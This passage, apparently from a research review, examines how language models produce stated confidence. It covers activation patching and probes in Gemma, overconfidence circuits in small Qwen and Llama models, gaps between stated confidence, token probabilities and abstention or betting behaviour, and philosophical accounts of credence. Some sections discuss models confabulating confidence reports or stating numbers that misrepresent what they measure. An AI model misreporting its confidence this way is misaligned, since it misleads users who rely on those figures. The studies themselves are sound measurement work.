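| All later tokens to the answer | Long | 70% |
| All later tokens except the newline to the answer | Long | 40% |

In the short prompt, cutting the final colon off from the question and answer had no more effect than the control, which counts against the just-in-time account. Cutting the colon off from the newline did have an effect, mostly in layers 30–36. Cutting the newline off from the answer had its effect in earlier layers, 22–28, as expected if the signal forms at the newline and then moves to the colon.

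In the long prompt, however, blocking the direct link between the newline and the final colon had no effect, presumably because the signal travels through the more than one hundred tokens between them. In the last row, 40% of the ratings still changed when only the newline could draw on the answer, so other tokens must normally take some information from the answer directly. Some of those tokens belong to the request, so the network may do part of its evaluation after the request begins. Kumaran and colleagues regard cached retrieval as the main route but not the only one.

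The pattern held when the prompt asked for a number from 0 to 100, in tests on Qwen 2.5 7B (a smaller Chinese open-weight model), and when Gemma answered a set of mathematics problems. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test, inserting a high-confidence signal raised low ratings, but inserting a low-confidence signal had no significant effect on high ones. Patching and swapping gave similar results in Magistral Small, a reasoning model from the French company Mistral that writes out its working before it answers, but noising the newline had no effect. Probes found information about confidence throughout the written working, with more towards the end, so this information could probably reach the final colon from there.

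### First-order and second-order confidence

Neuroscientists who study decisions have two accounts of confidence. On a *first-order* account, confidence is the strength of the signal that produced the choice, so someone judging which of two lights is brighter feels sure when the difference looks large. On a *second-order* account, confidence comes from a separate evaluation of the choice that uses partly different information. For a language model, the first-order signal would be the token probabilities of the answer.

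Kumaran and colleagues argue for the second-order account. Steering, patching and noising the activity at the colon just before the answer, where the network computes the probabilities of the answer's first token, did not change the rating. Six summaries of the answer's log-probabilities (the logarithms of its token probabilities), such as the mean and the minimum, together explained 10% of the variance in stated confidence. Adding the activity at the newline in layer 40 explained a further 38%. For comparison, Gemma's ratings in the earlier run, which used the same questions and answers but arranged the instructions differently, explained 40%.

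The 38% figure measures the information present at the newline at layer 40. That is well after the layers where interventions at the newline had most effect, so the final colon may not use it all. Gemma's stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones slightly less well than the mean log-probability did (AUROC 0.71 against 0.75), so much of the extra information at the newline may have little to do with whether the answer is right.

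In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) showed Gemma its own answers and asked whether each was correct. Gemma accepted 98% of the right answers and 68% of the wrong ones. Among the wrong answers, its earlier stated confidence predicted which ones it would reject (AUROC 0.74), while the log-probabilities did no better than chance (0.48). This contrast is better evidence against a purely first-order system than the paper's argument that such a system could not detect its own errors, since it always picks the answer it finds most probable. That argument is strictly true only when there are two options. If the most probable of many answers has a probability of 0.3, a first-order system would report that that answer is probably wrong.

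In the same study, restoring the newline's activity after corrupting the answer brought back about 74% of Gemma's ability to detect errors. But wiping out the newline alone made no difference, because the last token of the answer holds much the same signal. The newline is still a convenient place to observe the evaluation. According to *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026), activity at this position in a later Gemma model also predicts whether the model will withhold its answer.

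There is also a first-order signal when a model chooses between two options, which is the gap between their *logits*, the raw scores that the network converts into token probabilities. Suppose the model has to pick the larger of two cities, and its estimates of their sizes are roughly right but noisy. As the difference in size grows, the gap should widen for correct choices and shrink for errors. It should shrink for errors because a wrong choice then requires a larger misjudgement, which will usually be only just large enough to produce the wrong answer.

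*The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026) reports this pattern in a Qwen model given 50,000 pairs of cities, even though the model chose correctly only 61.8% of the time. A Gemma model showed the same pattern, as did most combinations of models and simple visual tasks. On harder questions about pictures, the gap no longer shrank for errors. The paper suggests that both kinds of confidence may coexist, with stated confidence adding a second stage to the signal behind the choice.

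The city experiment is also relevant to what the weights store, because the populations were not in the prompt. The model must have drawn on graded information, not just a list of which cities are larger than which. But a single rough size for each city, rather than a probability distribution, would be enough to produce the pattern.

### A signal in the conversation is not a store in the weights

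Gemma's stated confidence is at least partly a readout of an internal state that forms before the request for a rating and influences the rating. This rules out one form of after-the-fact construction, in which the network produces the number entirely after the request.

But the cache is empty until the answer is complete, and it disappears when the conversation ends. The experiments do not show how the network fills it. The network might look up what it has learned about hares and check the answer against that, which would draw on facts stored in the weights but not on a stored probability. It might also rely on cues in the text, such as how obscure the question sounds or whether the answer is the right sort of word. It would then still be constructing its confidence from context, a few tokens earlier than the just-in-time account supposes.

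It is also unclear what would correspond to the cache for a credence about the world. If a prompt asks for the chance of rain in Leeds, the number is the answer, so there is no earlier answer to evaluate. Researchers could still apply the same methods to a prompt that describes the event first ("rain in Leeds on 14 June"), then breaks the line, and only then asks for a probability. If swapping the activity at that line break between prompts about likely and unlikely events changed the stated probabilities, the network would have formed a credence before the request. Researchers would then have to find out whether that credence came from a stored number, a generative model, or the wording of the description.

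### Circuits that inflate confidence

Even when a model evaluates its answer internally, the confidence it states may not be sensible. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that, under simple prompts, instruction-tuned models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time. In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of the network responsible for this high confidence in two such models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B.

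The models answered factual questions and then rated each answer from 0 to 99. For every wrong answer, the researchers made a second prompt that replaced the model's answer with the true one. For example, when asked for Henry Feilden's occupation, the model answered "architect", so the second prompt used "politician" instead. Everything else stayed the same, so differences in activity between the two prompts reflect the change of answer.

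A rating can be any of a hundred numbers, so there is no single token to track. The researchers took the average logit of six high ratings (from 70 to 99) and subtracted the average logit of six low ones (from 0 to 30). Changes in this *logit difference* correlated with changes in the stated confidence at 0.82 in Qwen and 0.73 in Llama.

To find the circuits, the researchers used only the pairs in which the true answer sharply lowered the logit difference, meaning the model was more confident in its own wrong answer than in the true one. They then estimated how much each connection in the network contributed to that drop. In Qwen, the important parts were nearly all *MLP blocks*, which process each position separately, in the last third of the network. In Llama, they included two attention heads in the middle layers and several later MLP blocks. Within each model, mostly the same parts were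 important on three different sets of questions.

These circuits are small. Keeping only the 3,000 strongest connections, less than 0.6% of the total, preserved at least 70% of the effect. Cutting those connections removed 74–79% of the logit difference.

A control experiment on Qwen changes what the circuit seems to do. The researchers tried four replacements for the model's wrong answer and measured the average change in the logit difference:

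| Replacement | Example | Change |
|---|---|---|
| True answer | politician | −8.50 |
| Another name for the true answer | political leader | −8.24 |
| Plausible wrong answer | priest | −7.71 |
| Unrelated phrase of similar length | board game | −8.68 |

Confidence in "board game" fell about as much as confidence in the correct answer. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the circuit raises confidence in whatever answer the model has committed to, largely regardless of whether that answer is right. One could also say that the circuit responds to whether an answer is one the model would give.

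The circuit is only part of the system, however. When the researchers analysed the pairs in which the true answer *raised* confidence, the top ten components were all different. So Qwen has parts that respond differently when someone corrects its mistakes.

### Testing the calibration gain

Zhao and colleagues then intervened on the ten most important components while the models rated all their answers, right and wrong. *Mean ablation* replaces a component's output with its average over the prompts with substituted answers. Steering subtracts a fraction of the difference between the component's outputs on the two kinds of prompt. The table shows results for Llama on PopQA, a set of 14,267 questions, many about obscure people and things.

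| Intervention | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.570 | 0.495 |
| Mean ablation | 0.018 | 0.161 |
| Steering, strength 0.3 | 0.338 | 0.287 |
| Steering, strength 0.4 | 0.196 | 0.189 |
| Steering, strength 0.5 | 0.063 | 0.146 |
| Steering, strength 0.6 | 0.020 | 0.161 |
| Steering, strength 0.8 | 0.031 | 0.163 |

A model can get an ECE of zero by always stating its overall accuracy, like the forecaster who gave a 40% chance of rain every day. An ECE of 0.018 therefore doesn't show that a model can tell which of its answers are more likely to be right. A model that always states its accuracy *a* has a Brier score of *a*(1 − *a*), so a score of 0.161 corresponds to an accuracy of about 20%.

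Llama's results without any intervention suggest that its accuracy was about 22%. When a model gives all its answers roughly the same inflated rating, its Brier score is about *a*(1 − *a*) plus the square of the gap between rating and accuracy, where *a* is the accuracy. Llama's gap was 0.570, or 0.325 when squared. Subtracting this from its Brier score of 0.495 leaves 0.170, which gives the 22% figure. The estimate is rough because Llama's ratings did vary. Still, mean ablation appears to have made Llama rate nearly every answer at about 20%, so that its ratings barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

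The steering results support this. Increasing the steering strength from 0.5 to 0.6 cuts the ECE from 0.063 to 0.020 but makes the Brier score worse. The ratings get closer to the accuracy on average but become worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, so choosing a strength by ECE would select the wrong setting. At 0.5, the Brier score of 0.146 is better than that of the constant report, so the ratings still carry some useful information.

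Qwen's results are similar. Its average rating on PopQA was 66% and its ECE was 0.492, which implies an accuracy of about 17%. Always reporting 17% would give a Brier score of 0.141, and the best steered version scored 0.130. On MMLU, where Qwen got 62.5% of the questions right, steering improved the Brier score from 0.310 to 0.263, but always reporting 62.5% would give 0.234.

Most of the gain therefore comes from lowering the average rating, which much simpler methods can also do. Platt scaling, which fits a curve from stated confidence to accuracy using questions with known answers, brought Llama's ECE on PopQA down to 0.008 without changing the network. Zhao and colleagues present the improvement as further evidence that the circuit drives overconfidence, and don't claim to have the best calibrator. The improvement is good evidence that the circuit raises ratings overall, but much weaker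 evidence that removing it uncovers a well-calibrated judgement.

Calibration can also improve for reasons unrelated to the concept a researcher is studying. *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity* (2026) reports that training a model with random directions improved its calibration, though less than training with a direction for ambiguity.

### Separate directions for accuracy and stated confidence

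Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, asked whether a network states its confidence using the same information it holds about its own accuracy. They studied three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. With one prompt, they asked each model only to solve a problem. They collected 50 answers per problem from each model and trained a probe to predict the share of correct answers from the model's activity at the end of the prompt, before it had written anything. In Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's output correlated with actual accuracy at 0.80. With another prompt, they asked the model only to rate how likely it was to solve the problem, and they trained a second probe to predict that rating.

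Miao and Ungar compared the probes using *cosine similarity*, which is 1 for two directions that coincide, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. The similarity stayed below 0.04 in every layer. Qwen's residual stream has 3,584 dimensions, and two random directions in a space that large would usually have a similarity within about 0.03 of zero. By this measure, the direction that predicts accuracy is almost unrelated to the one that predicts stated confidence.

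Two probes can point in perpendicular directions and still give related predictions if activity along both directions tends to rise and fall together. Miao and Ungar therefore also compared groups of directions. Removing the ten directions that best predicted accuracy left the confidence probe with 96–99% of its predictive power. The two groups did overlap slightly. The most closely related combinations of directions from each group had a correlation of 0.23 to 0.36 in most layers, and 0.40 at most.

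The result also depends on the method. When the researchers defined each direction as a difference between averages (high minus low confidence, high minus low accuracy), the similarity between the two rose to 0.26 in one layer under the prompt that asked only for confidence. It fell as low as −0.63 under a prompt that also asked the model to solve the problem, an effect they call *reasoning contamination*. But that prompt asked for the rating first, and they recorded the activity before the model had written any reasoning, so the change must come from the model being asked to do both tasks and not from the reasoning itself.

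Steering along the confidence direction could move Mistral-7B's average rating on mathematics problems from 65% down to 23% or up to 99%. Miao and Ungar built this direction from prompts that told the model how confident to be, for example by instructing it to assume it was probably wrong, so the direction may partly represent compliance with those instructions. Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, avoided this problem by using ratings that the models gave without such instructions. In three reasoning models with 32 billion parameters, they found confidence directions that were similar across five sets of questions (similarity of at least 0.85), and steering along them raised or lowered the stated number. Steering along a direction that separated the answers a model settled on from those it went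 on to reconsider had much less effect on the number.

Miao and Ungar then combined their two findings. For each question, they used the probe to estimate the model's accuracy and steered the model until it stated roughly that figure. Mistral's ECE on mathematics fell from 0.351 to 0.033. This mainly confirms that the probe is good, since the researchers could have reported its estimate directly. But it also shows that the network held usable information about its accuracy that its stated confidence barely reflected.

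### A real evaluation and a distorting writer

These studies' seemingly conflicting results are compatible if the network first evaluates its answer and later layers then produce a number that depends only partly on that evaluation. In Gemma, stated confidence depends on an evaluation of the answer. In the two 3B models, a circuit raises stated confidence almost regardless of whether the answer is correct. In the 7B and 8B models, stated confidence has little relation to the network's internal information about its own accuracy.

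The positions and layers fit this order. Gemma forms its signal at the newline about a third of the way through the network and retrieves it at the final colon about halfway through. The inflating circuits in Qwen and Llama also act at the final position, mostly in the second half of the network.

The later layers could distort the evaluation in two ways. First, they might push every rating up. If they turned an internal estimate *e* into 0.7 + 0.3*e*, estimates of 0.3 and 0.8 would become 0.79 and 0.94, which are far too high but still in the right order, so rescaling would correct them. Second, they might mix in something unrelated to accuracy, such as how firmly the model has committed itself to the answer. This would disturb the order, which rescaling could not correct. Zhao and colleagues' circuit clearly raises the ratings, and Miao and Ungar's nearly perpendicular directions suggest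 that the order is distorted as well. In a model trained for forecasting, Sarfati and colleagues found mostly the first problem, since a probe was better calibrated than the stated probability (an ECE of 0.044 against 0.093) but ranked predictions no better.

This account combines results from different networks, and the differences between them may matter. Gemma has about nine times as many parameters as the models with the inflating circuits, and its stated confidence may reflect its internal evaluation more faithfully. The accuracy probe also uses activity from before the network answers, so it may measure how hard a question is, while the signal at Gemma's newline concerns a particular answer. A direct test would look for both stages in one network. Researchers could replace the newline activity for a confident answer with that from a doubtful one, first with the inflating circuit intact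 and then with it disabled. If the circuit only raises the overall level of confidence, the swap should shift the logits by about the same amount both times. If the circuit overrides the evaluation, the swap should have a larger effect when the circuit is disabled.

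## Stated confidence, token probabilities and choices: which is the credence

A model's stated confidence depends only partly on its internal evaluation of the answer, so other signals are also candidates for its credence. Suppose a model picks "Canberra" from four options with a token probability of 0.6 and rates that answer 90% likely to be right, but chooses not to show it to a user. These three signals suggest three different degrees of belief. Researchers have measured how often such signals disagree, mostly for confidence in answers, and philosophers have asked whether there is any fact about which one is right.

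### How far the signals disagree

In 2023 Kevin Liu and colleagues compared two ways of finding out whether a language model takes a statement to be true, which were querying the model for the statement's probability and training a probe on its internal activity. The two methods often disagreed, and probes tended to be more accurate. Liu and colleagues found that many of these disagreements, which some researchers had read as a sign that models lie, could be explained by the probes' better calibration on uncertain statements.

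*When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger comparison, covering 30 open-weight models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. In eight tasks with fixed options, each model chose an option and rated its confidence from 0 to 10. The researchers compared this rating with the token probability of the chosen option. Across individual questions, the average correlation was 0.135. At that strength, one measure accounts for about 2% of the variation in the other.

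The correlation rose to 0.48 when they first averaged each model's figures over a whole task. But this mostly reflects a difference between kinds of model. Instruction-tuned models had higher averages on both measures than other models, and among the instruction-tuned models alone the averages were uncorrelated (−0.005). The averages therefore make the two signals seem to agree far better than they do on any particular question.

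Ratings also bunched near the top of the scale, and if a model writes 9 for nearly everything, its ratings can't vary much with any other measure. Zhang and colleagues therefore describe stated confidence as a "lossy channel" from internal confidence to text. The ratings still carry some information. In a small test with GPT-4.1 nano, a vote among 16 sampled answers per question was right 73.1% of the time, and weighting each vote by its stated confidence raised this to 78.3%. However, describing stated confidence as a channel assumes that the rating and the token probability have a common source. We would also expect a low correlation if they measured different things.

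"Token probability" can refer to several signals. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* reports that token probabilities were the best calibrated signal on multiple-choice questions and that stated numbers were the worst. Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, found that stated confidence was better calibrated, with an average ECE of 0.127, compared with 0.428 for token probabilities. The studies used different models and questions, but how they measured token probability probably matters too. Pal and colleagues showed the model its answer, asked whether it was correct, and read off the probabilities of "yes" and "no". Those probabilities reflect the model's judgement of an answer it has already given, which may differ from the probability with which it chose that answer.

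### Committing to an answer or abstaining

We can also find out what a signal measures by seeing what it predicts. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Dharshan Kumaran asked whether stated confidence better predicts that an answer is right or that the model will stand by it.

Each trial had three steps, run as separate calls. The model first chose an answer to a multiple-choice question. It then saw the question and its answer and rated the answer, either in one of ten classes or from 0 to 100. Finally, it saw both again and decided whether to show the answer to a user or abstain. Only the third prompt mentioned abstaining, and it warned that some questions had no correct option and that it was "better to be safe than sorry".

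Kumaran also recorded the token probability of the chosen option and calibrated it on a separate set of questions. For each signal, he calculated one AUROC for ranking right answers above wrong ones and another for ranking committed answers above withheld ones. The *decision–truth gap* is the second AUROC minus the first. The table covers four models that answered without written reasoning, each on two sets of questions.

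| Signal | AUROC for correctness | Decision–truth gap: median | Decision–truth gap: range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, ten classes | 0.53 to 0.65 | +0.13 | +0.05 to +0.26 |
| Stated confidence, 0–100 | 0.51 to 0.68 | +0.20 | −0.05 to +0.25 |
| Calibrated token probability | 0.62 to 0.80 | +0.02 | −0.06 to +0.14 |

The second row leaves out one of the eight combinations, in which Gemma 4 rated more than 98% of its answers at 100.

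Stated confidence predicted the model's own decision considerably better than it predicted the truth, while token probabilities predicted both about equally well. In 15 of 16 combinations of four reasoning models and four question sets, stated confidence again predicted the decision better than the truth (the median gap across all 16 was +0.16). But in these models, stated confidence also predicted correctness better than token probabilities did in four of the seven combinations where Kumaran could compare them. A reasoning model has usually written out its conclusion before it reaches the answer token, so that token's probability reflects little of the model's earlier uncertainty.

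Kumaran concludes that stated confidence is mainly a report of how ready the model is to commit to its answer. It may still contain some information about correctness, but he claims it contains more about the coming decision.

### Readiness to commit, or one mistaken estimate used twice

A positive gap would also appear if the model abstained whenever its confidence fell below a threshold. Confidence would then predict the model's decisions almost perfectly, even if it poorly predicted whether the answers were right. Kumaran therefore compares two accounts that both include a threshold. In the first, stated confidence is a noisy reading of the evidence that the answer is right. In the second, it combines that evidence with an independent inclination to answer or abstain.

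To separate the two accounts, Kumaran used the token probability as a stand-in for the evidence, predicted each rating from it with a linear regression, and kept the remainder. He argues that under the first account the remainder is noise and should predict neither abstention nor correctness, while under the second it should predict abstention but not correctness. For the ten-class ratings, the remainder had a median AUROC of 0.64 for abstention but was no better than chance for correctness (0.49). When he reversed the procedure and removed stated confidence from the token probability, the remainder still predicted both (0.63 and 0.69). He takes this as support for the second account.

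The test is weaker than it looks, because noise in a model's stated confidence can predict a decision that depends on that confidence. Suppose the stated confidence is the evidence plus or minus an error of 0.2, and the model abstains when its stated confidence is below 0.5. The four cases in this table are equally common.

| Chance that the answer is right | Error | Stated confidence | Decision |
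|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | −0.2 | 0.2 | abstain |
| 0.6 | −0.2 | 0.4 | abstain |
| 0.4 | +0.2 | 0.6 | commit |
| 0.6 | +0.2 | 0.8 | commit |

Stated confidence predicts the decision perfectly (AUROC 1) but correctness only slightly better than chance (0.55). Subtracting the evidence from stated confidence leaves only the error, which predicts the decision perfectly and correctness not at all. Kumaran expects this pattern under the second account, yet this model has no inclination to commit apart from its estimate of correctness.

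The models rated and decided in separate calls, so the error would have to be the same in both. Random sampling can't explain this, because the models in the table of gaps always wrote their most probable token. A stable misjudgement could explain it. For example, a model that overestimates how likely answers with familiar names are to be correct will rate them too highly and commit to them too readily. The experiment shows that ratings and decisions share a factor that has little to do with correctness and that token probabilities don't capture. It doesn't show whether this factor is a readiness to commit or a mistaken estimate of correctness, which would still be a credence.

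Kumaran also trained a probe on the internal activity of Gemma 4 31B. Just after the answer, before any mention of abstaining, the probe predicted whether the model would later abstain with an AUROC of 0.94, but predicted whether the answer was correct with only 0.66. At the end of the question, before the model answered, the figures were 0.68 and 0.53. So whether the model will keep its answer is largely settled soon after it answers, but this too fits either reading.

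For the steering test, Kumaran took the direction that separates high ratings from low ones and removed the part it shares with the corresponding direction for token probabilities. He added the remainder at the point where the model decides. Pushing towards low confidence made Gemma abstain more often. Pushing towards high confidence had a smaller effect, probably because Gemma already abstained on only 15% of questions. Adding the direction specific to token probabilities also changed the decision. Both kinds of confidence therefore seem to influence what the model does.

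*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* reports a larger effect in an earlier experiment, where steering along a direction based on token probabilities moved Gemma 3 27B's abstention rate from 66.5% to 7.0%. The researchers built this direction by contrasting questions where the best answer was much more probable than the option to abstain with questions where the two were close. The direction therefore partly represents the choice between answering and abstaining, so some of its effect on that choice is unsurprising.

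### When choices ignore stated confidence

Two other studies seem to contradict this, since they found that models often act against their stated confidence.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, told models that a right answer earned one point, a wrong one lost λ points, and abstaining scored zero. As with a bet at given odds, answering is worthwhile only if the model's confidence is at least λ/(1 + λ). The threshold is 50% for a penalty of 1, about 91% for a penalty of 10, and 99% for a penalty of 100.

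As the penalty rose from 0.1 to 100, the models kept answering almost every question, and their stated confidence hardly changed. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, the reasoning version of DeepSeek-V3.2 stated an average confidence of 76%. For penalties of 10 or more, its decisions matched the rule only 12% of the time. GPT-5 mini stated 67% on average and matched the rule 26% of the time. Telling models to use their confidence when deciding made almost no difference.

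The researchers then applied the rule themselves, withholding every answer whose stated confidence was too low for the penalty. DeepSeek's score, adjusted for the size of the penalty, rose from −0.61 to −0.03. Wang and colleagues take such gains as evidence that the models' confidence is useful but that the models don't use it. But even with the rule, none of the ten models reached zero, the score for never answering. Most of the improvement on these questions must have come from answering less, and the stated confidences were still too high to identify which answers were worth the risk of a penalty.

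These results are compatible with Kumaran's, because Kumaran's experiment tests whether a model is less confident in the answers it withholds than in those it gives, while Wang and colleagues test whether its confidence threshold for answering rises with the penalty. A model could rate three answers at 20%, 50% and 90% and withhold only the first, whatever the penalty. Its ratings would predict its decisions perfectly, so Kumaran's method would give an AUROC of 1. But with a penalty of 10 it should withhold all three, so Wang and colleagues would count two of its three decisions as wrong.

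Other changes to the prompt can move the threshold. When Kumaran removed the warning about being safe rather than sorry, GPT-4o's abstention rate on one set of questions fell from 72% to 35%. The earlier steering study also told models to abstain when their confidence was below a stated percentage, and found that they used their confidence to do so. Gemma 3 barely responded to the original instruction, though, so the researchers tried 20 rewordings to find the one that worked best. Perhaps models can follow a given threshold but do not work one out from a penalty. No experiment has compared the two kinds of instruction on the same models and questions.

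Pal and colleagues ran a wider set of tests on seven models, the strongest of which was Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the first test, models gave probabilities for open questions from the forecasting site Metaculus and then bet up to $100 on them at given odds. Only this test concerns credences about the world. If a model gives an event a 60% probability and the market odds imply 25%, each dollar bet on "yes" returns $4 if the event happens, or $2.40 on average by the model's own estimate, so the model should bet on "yes".

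Models bet on the side favoured by their stated or token-based probability at most 79% of the time, and some, including the GPT models, bet against it more often than not. Nearly all of them had bet correctly on a fair coin, so the arithmetic of betting was not the main obstacle. But the odds are also evidence. A forecaster who says 60% and then learns that the market probability is 25% might reasonably reconsider, although the models were instructed to bet according to their own beliefs.

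The models nearly always bet on the same side whether the instructions asked them to maximise their expected money or its logarithm, which rewards caution, so their bets were not random. They might have acted on a steadier probability than the one they stated. Or they might have followed a simple habit, such as siding with the favourite, which would produce consistent bets without any credence.

In one of the other two tests, models could look up an answer with a search tool. In the other, a user told them their answer was wrong. Pal and colleagues measured whether models searched less and kept their answers more often as their confidence rose. The correlations were mostly positive but moderate, and a few were close to zero. Like Kumaran's experiment, these tests depend on the order of the confidences and don't require any particular threshold, which may be why the models did better on them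 than at betting.

Averaged over the tests, repeated sampling matched behaviour best (0.614 on a scale from −1 to 1), followed by token probabilities (0.472) and stated confidence (0.361). But the researchers used sampling only in the test with the doubting user, where they did not use stated confidence at all. The ranking may reflect the difficulty of the tests more than the quality of the signals, so it does not establish that the sampled frequency is the real credence.

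Better calibration did not reliably predict more consistent behaviour (the correlation averaged 0.17). Pal and colleagues suggest this may be because their methods fail to find the belief that a model acts on, or because the model has no fixed belief to find.

### Keeling and Street's three claims

Whether the second possibility holds is both a philosophical and an empirical question. Keeling and Street divide the question into three parts and defend a claim about each.

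Their *semantic* claim is that researchers who say a model is 75% confident generally mean it literally. These researchers attribute confidence in propositions about films and geography, not about which token comes next, so the statement isn't shorthand for a token probability. Many of them also want models to be honest about their internal states and worry that a model might merely imitate a calibrated person. That worry makes sense only if they think there is a real confidence to report, so they mean more than that the model can be made to output a useful number.

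The *metaphysical* claim is that language models may plausibly have credences, though the evidence is inconclusive. Credences might best explain some abilities, such as finding a way through a space described in text, but statistical patterns in language might explain the same abilities. Probes can use a model's internal activity to predict whether a statement is true, which suggests that the model has some attitude towards the statement. Keeling and Street point out that this attitude need not be a belief, since a probe would succeed just as well if the model had desires that happened to be stronger for true statements. Even if the attitude is a belief, it might not come in degrees, as a credence does.

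Their *epistemic* claim is that current methods might give false results even if models have credences. They argue against each method separately.

A stated confidence comes from a random draw of tokens, so the model might have written a different number. Repeated sampling deals with this, but its results depend on the temperature and on whether the software excludes unlikely tokens. Keeling and Street think a temperature of 1 with no exclusions is reasonable, since training normally uses that temperature, but they see no reason to think that the spread of answers reflects a credence.

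Token probabilities are probabilities of words, so we need a rule for converting them into credences, which are degrees of belief in propositions. In the earlier example about rain in Leeds, "Yes" had a probability of 0.32 and "No" 0.48. Suppose that "Probably" has 0.10, "Unlikely" 0.04, and everything else 0.06. Using the probability of "Yes" as the credence gives 0.32, but ignores other ways of agreeing, such as "Sure". Even if we added those, the credences in rain and no rain would not sum to 1. The usual correction is to divide the probability of "Yes" by the total for "Yes" and "No", which gives 0.40 but ignores "Probably" and "Unlikely", although they also express degrees of belief. Counting "Yes" as 1, "Probably" as 0.7, "Unlikely" as 0.2 and "No" as 0 gives a weighted average of 0.42 across those four answers, but assumes that "Yes" means complete certainty. Under any of these rules,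 rewording the question can change the result.

### How well the sceptical arguments hold up

Some of these objections are stronger than others. Randomness makes a single report unreliable, but averaging several reports helps, as it does with noise in any measuring instrument. The demand for an exact rule may also be too strict. Psychologists only need answers on a questionnaire to vary with a person's anxiety, not to equal it.

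The argument about temperature has become harder to answer. Calibrating token probabilities means dividing the logits by a temperature chosen to fit the model's accuracy, and the best values in Kumaran's study ranged from 3.4 to 7.8. With two options whose logits differ by 5, the favourite has a probability of 0.99 at a temperature of 1 but only 0.73 at a temperature of 5. If the probabilities at a temperature of 1 are the credences, these models are very overconfident. They could be, since credences can be inaccurate, but the case for a temperature of 1 depends on training to predict text, and these models have since had instruction training, which pushes token probabilities towards the extremes.

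When Keeling and Street wrote in 2024, nobody had shown how an internal state could lead to a stated confidence. The swapping experiments in Gemma have since shown part of the mechanism, since changing the activity after an answer changed the confidence rating that followed. But Kumaran's results suggest that this activity has more to do with standing by the answer than with whether it is correct. Keeling and Street raised a similar possibility, that a model could have an attitude that correlates with the truth but isn't a belief about it.

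### Belief as interpretation or as representation

Whether the disagreement between these signals shows that models lack credences depends on what a credence is. Philosophers give two main kinds of answer. *Interpretationists*, such as Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson, hold that to have a belief is to behave in a way best explained by attributing that belief. *Representationalists*, such as Fodor, hold that a belief requires an internal state that stands for the proposition and plays the right part in causing behaviour.

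An interpretationist looks for the probabilities and preferences that together make the best sense of everything the model does, so no single signal has to be the credence. This can be hard to settle, because a change in preferences can make up for a change in probabilities. Suppose a model says 76% and answers despite a penalty of 10 for a mistake. It may be more than 91% confident. Or it may be 76% confident and give the penalty little weight, since answering at 76% makes sense as long as the model treats a mistake as no worse than losing 0.76/0.24, or about 3.2 points. If neither explanation fits its other choices, an interpretationist could conclude that the model has only a vague credence, or none.

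Keeling and Street discuss an even stricter version of this approach, common in economics, which treats credences as only a convenient summary of consistent choices. They argue that researchers who attribute confidence to language models can't mean this, because those researchers mostly study reports and repeated answers instead of choices. The researchers also want confidence to explain how the model works, which a summary of its choices couldn't do.

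Representationalists need a way to tell which internal state counts as the credence. Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein proposed four tests in 2024: the state should be accurate, coherent across related propositions, uniform across topics, and used by the model in what it does. They had already shown that accuracy alone is not enough, since two well-known kinds of probe that seemed to detect belief in true statements failed to generalise in basic ways, such as to statements containing "not".

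None of the candidates is known to pass all four tests. The activity after Gemma's answers does well on use, since it predicts and influences what the model does, but poorly on accuracy. Miao and Ungar's accuracy probe does well on accuracy but poorly on use, because the model's stated confidence barely reflects the information the probe detects. Nobody has checked either for coherence the way researchers have checked stated probabilities. Both also concern the model's answers, so even if one passed all four tests, it would not show that the model has a credence about rain.

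Levinstein and Herrmann also answered critics who say that a network trained only to predict words can't have beliefs. Evolution selected our ancestors only for leaving descendants, but we have beliefs because keeping track of the truth helped them do that. Keeping track of the truth might also help a network predict text. We would need experiments to find out whether this has led a given network to form beliefs.

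### Confabulation without a true credence

A model's stated confidence can be confabulated even if there is no fact about its credence to misreport. Confabulation requires only that no inner state produced the supposed report. A model that writes "I am 80% confident" because numbers like 80% usually follow such questions is confabulating, whether its real credence is 30% or it has none.

Interpretationists can accept that some of a model's reports are confabulated but will find it hard to say that all of them are. On their view, what a model says is part of the behaviour that determines its credences. If its stated probabilities were coherent, stable under rewording, and in line with its bets, they would count as its credences even if nobody could find a matching state inside the network. A representationalist would want to know how the network had produced them.

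A stated number can also depend on a real internal state but be presented as a measure of something else, an error that neither "readout" nor "confabulation" describes well. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn Different Forms of Metacognition*, trained ten open-weight models to predict whether they would answer factual questions correctly. On questions close to the training data, the trained confidence tracked accuracy. In other subjects it tracked how concentrated the model's own answers were, so a model that would reliably give the same wrong answer also reported high confidence. The number reflected the model's consistency fairly well but was presented as its chance of being right. If Kumaran's interpretation is correct, ordinary stated confidence has a similar fault, because it reflects the model's readiness to commit but is also presented as its chance of being right.

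## How the prompt and the written reasoning change the number

If a stated probability reflects a credence, it should change when the prompt contains new evidence and stay the same when only the wording, the answer scale or the user's tone changes. Bayes' rule makes this distinction precise. For example, to update the chance of rain after an observation, you multiply the odds of rain by the *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more likely the observation is on wet days than on dry ones. Suppose the chance of rain is 40%, so the odds are 0.4/0.6 = 0.67. If the barometer falls before 70% of wet days and 20% of dry ones, the ratio is 3.5, the odds become 2.33, and the chance of rain rises to 70%. A given number from a random generator is equally likely before wet and dry days, so its ratio is 1 and the chance of rain stays at 40%.

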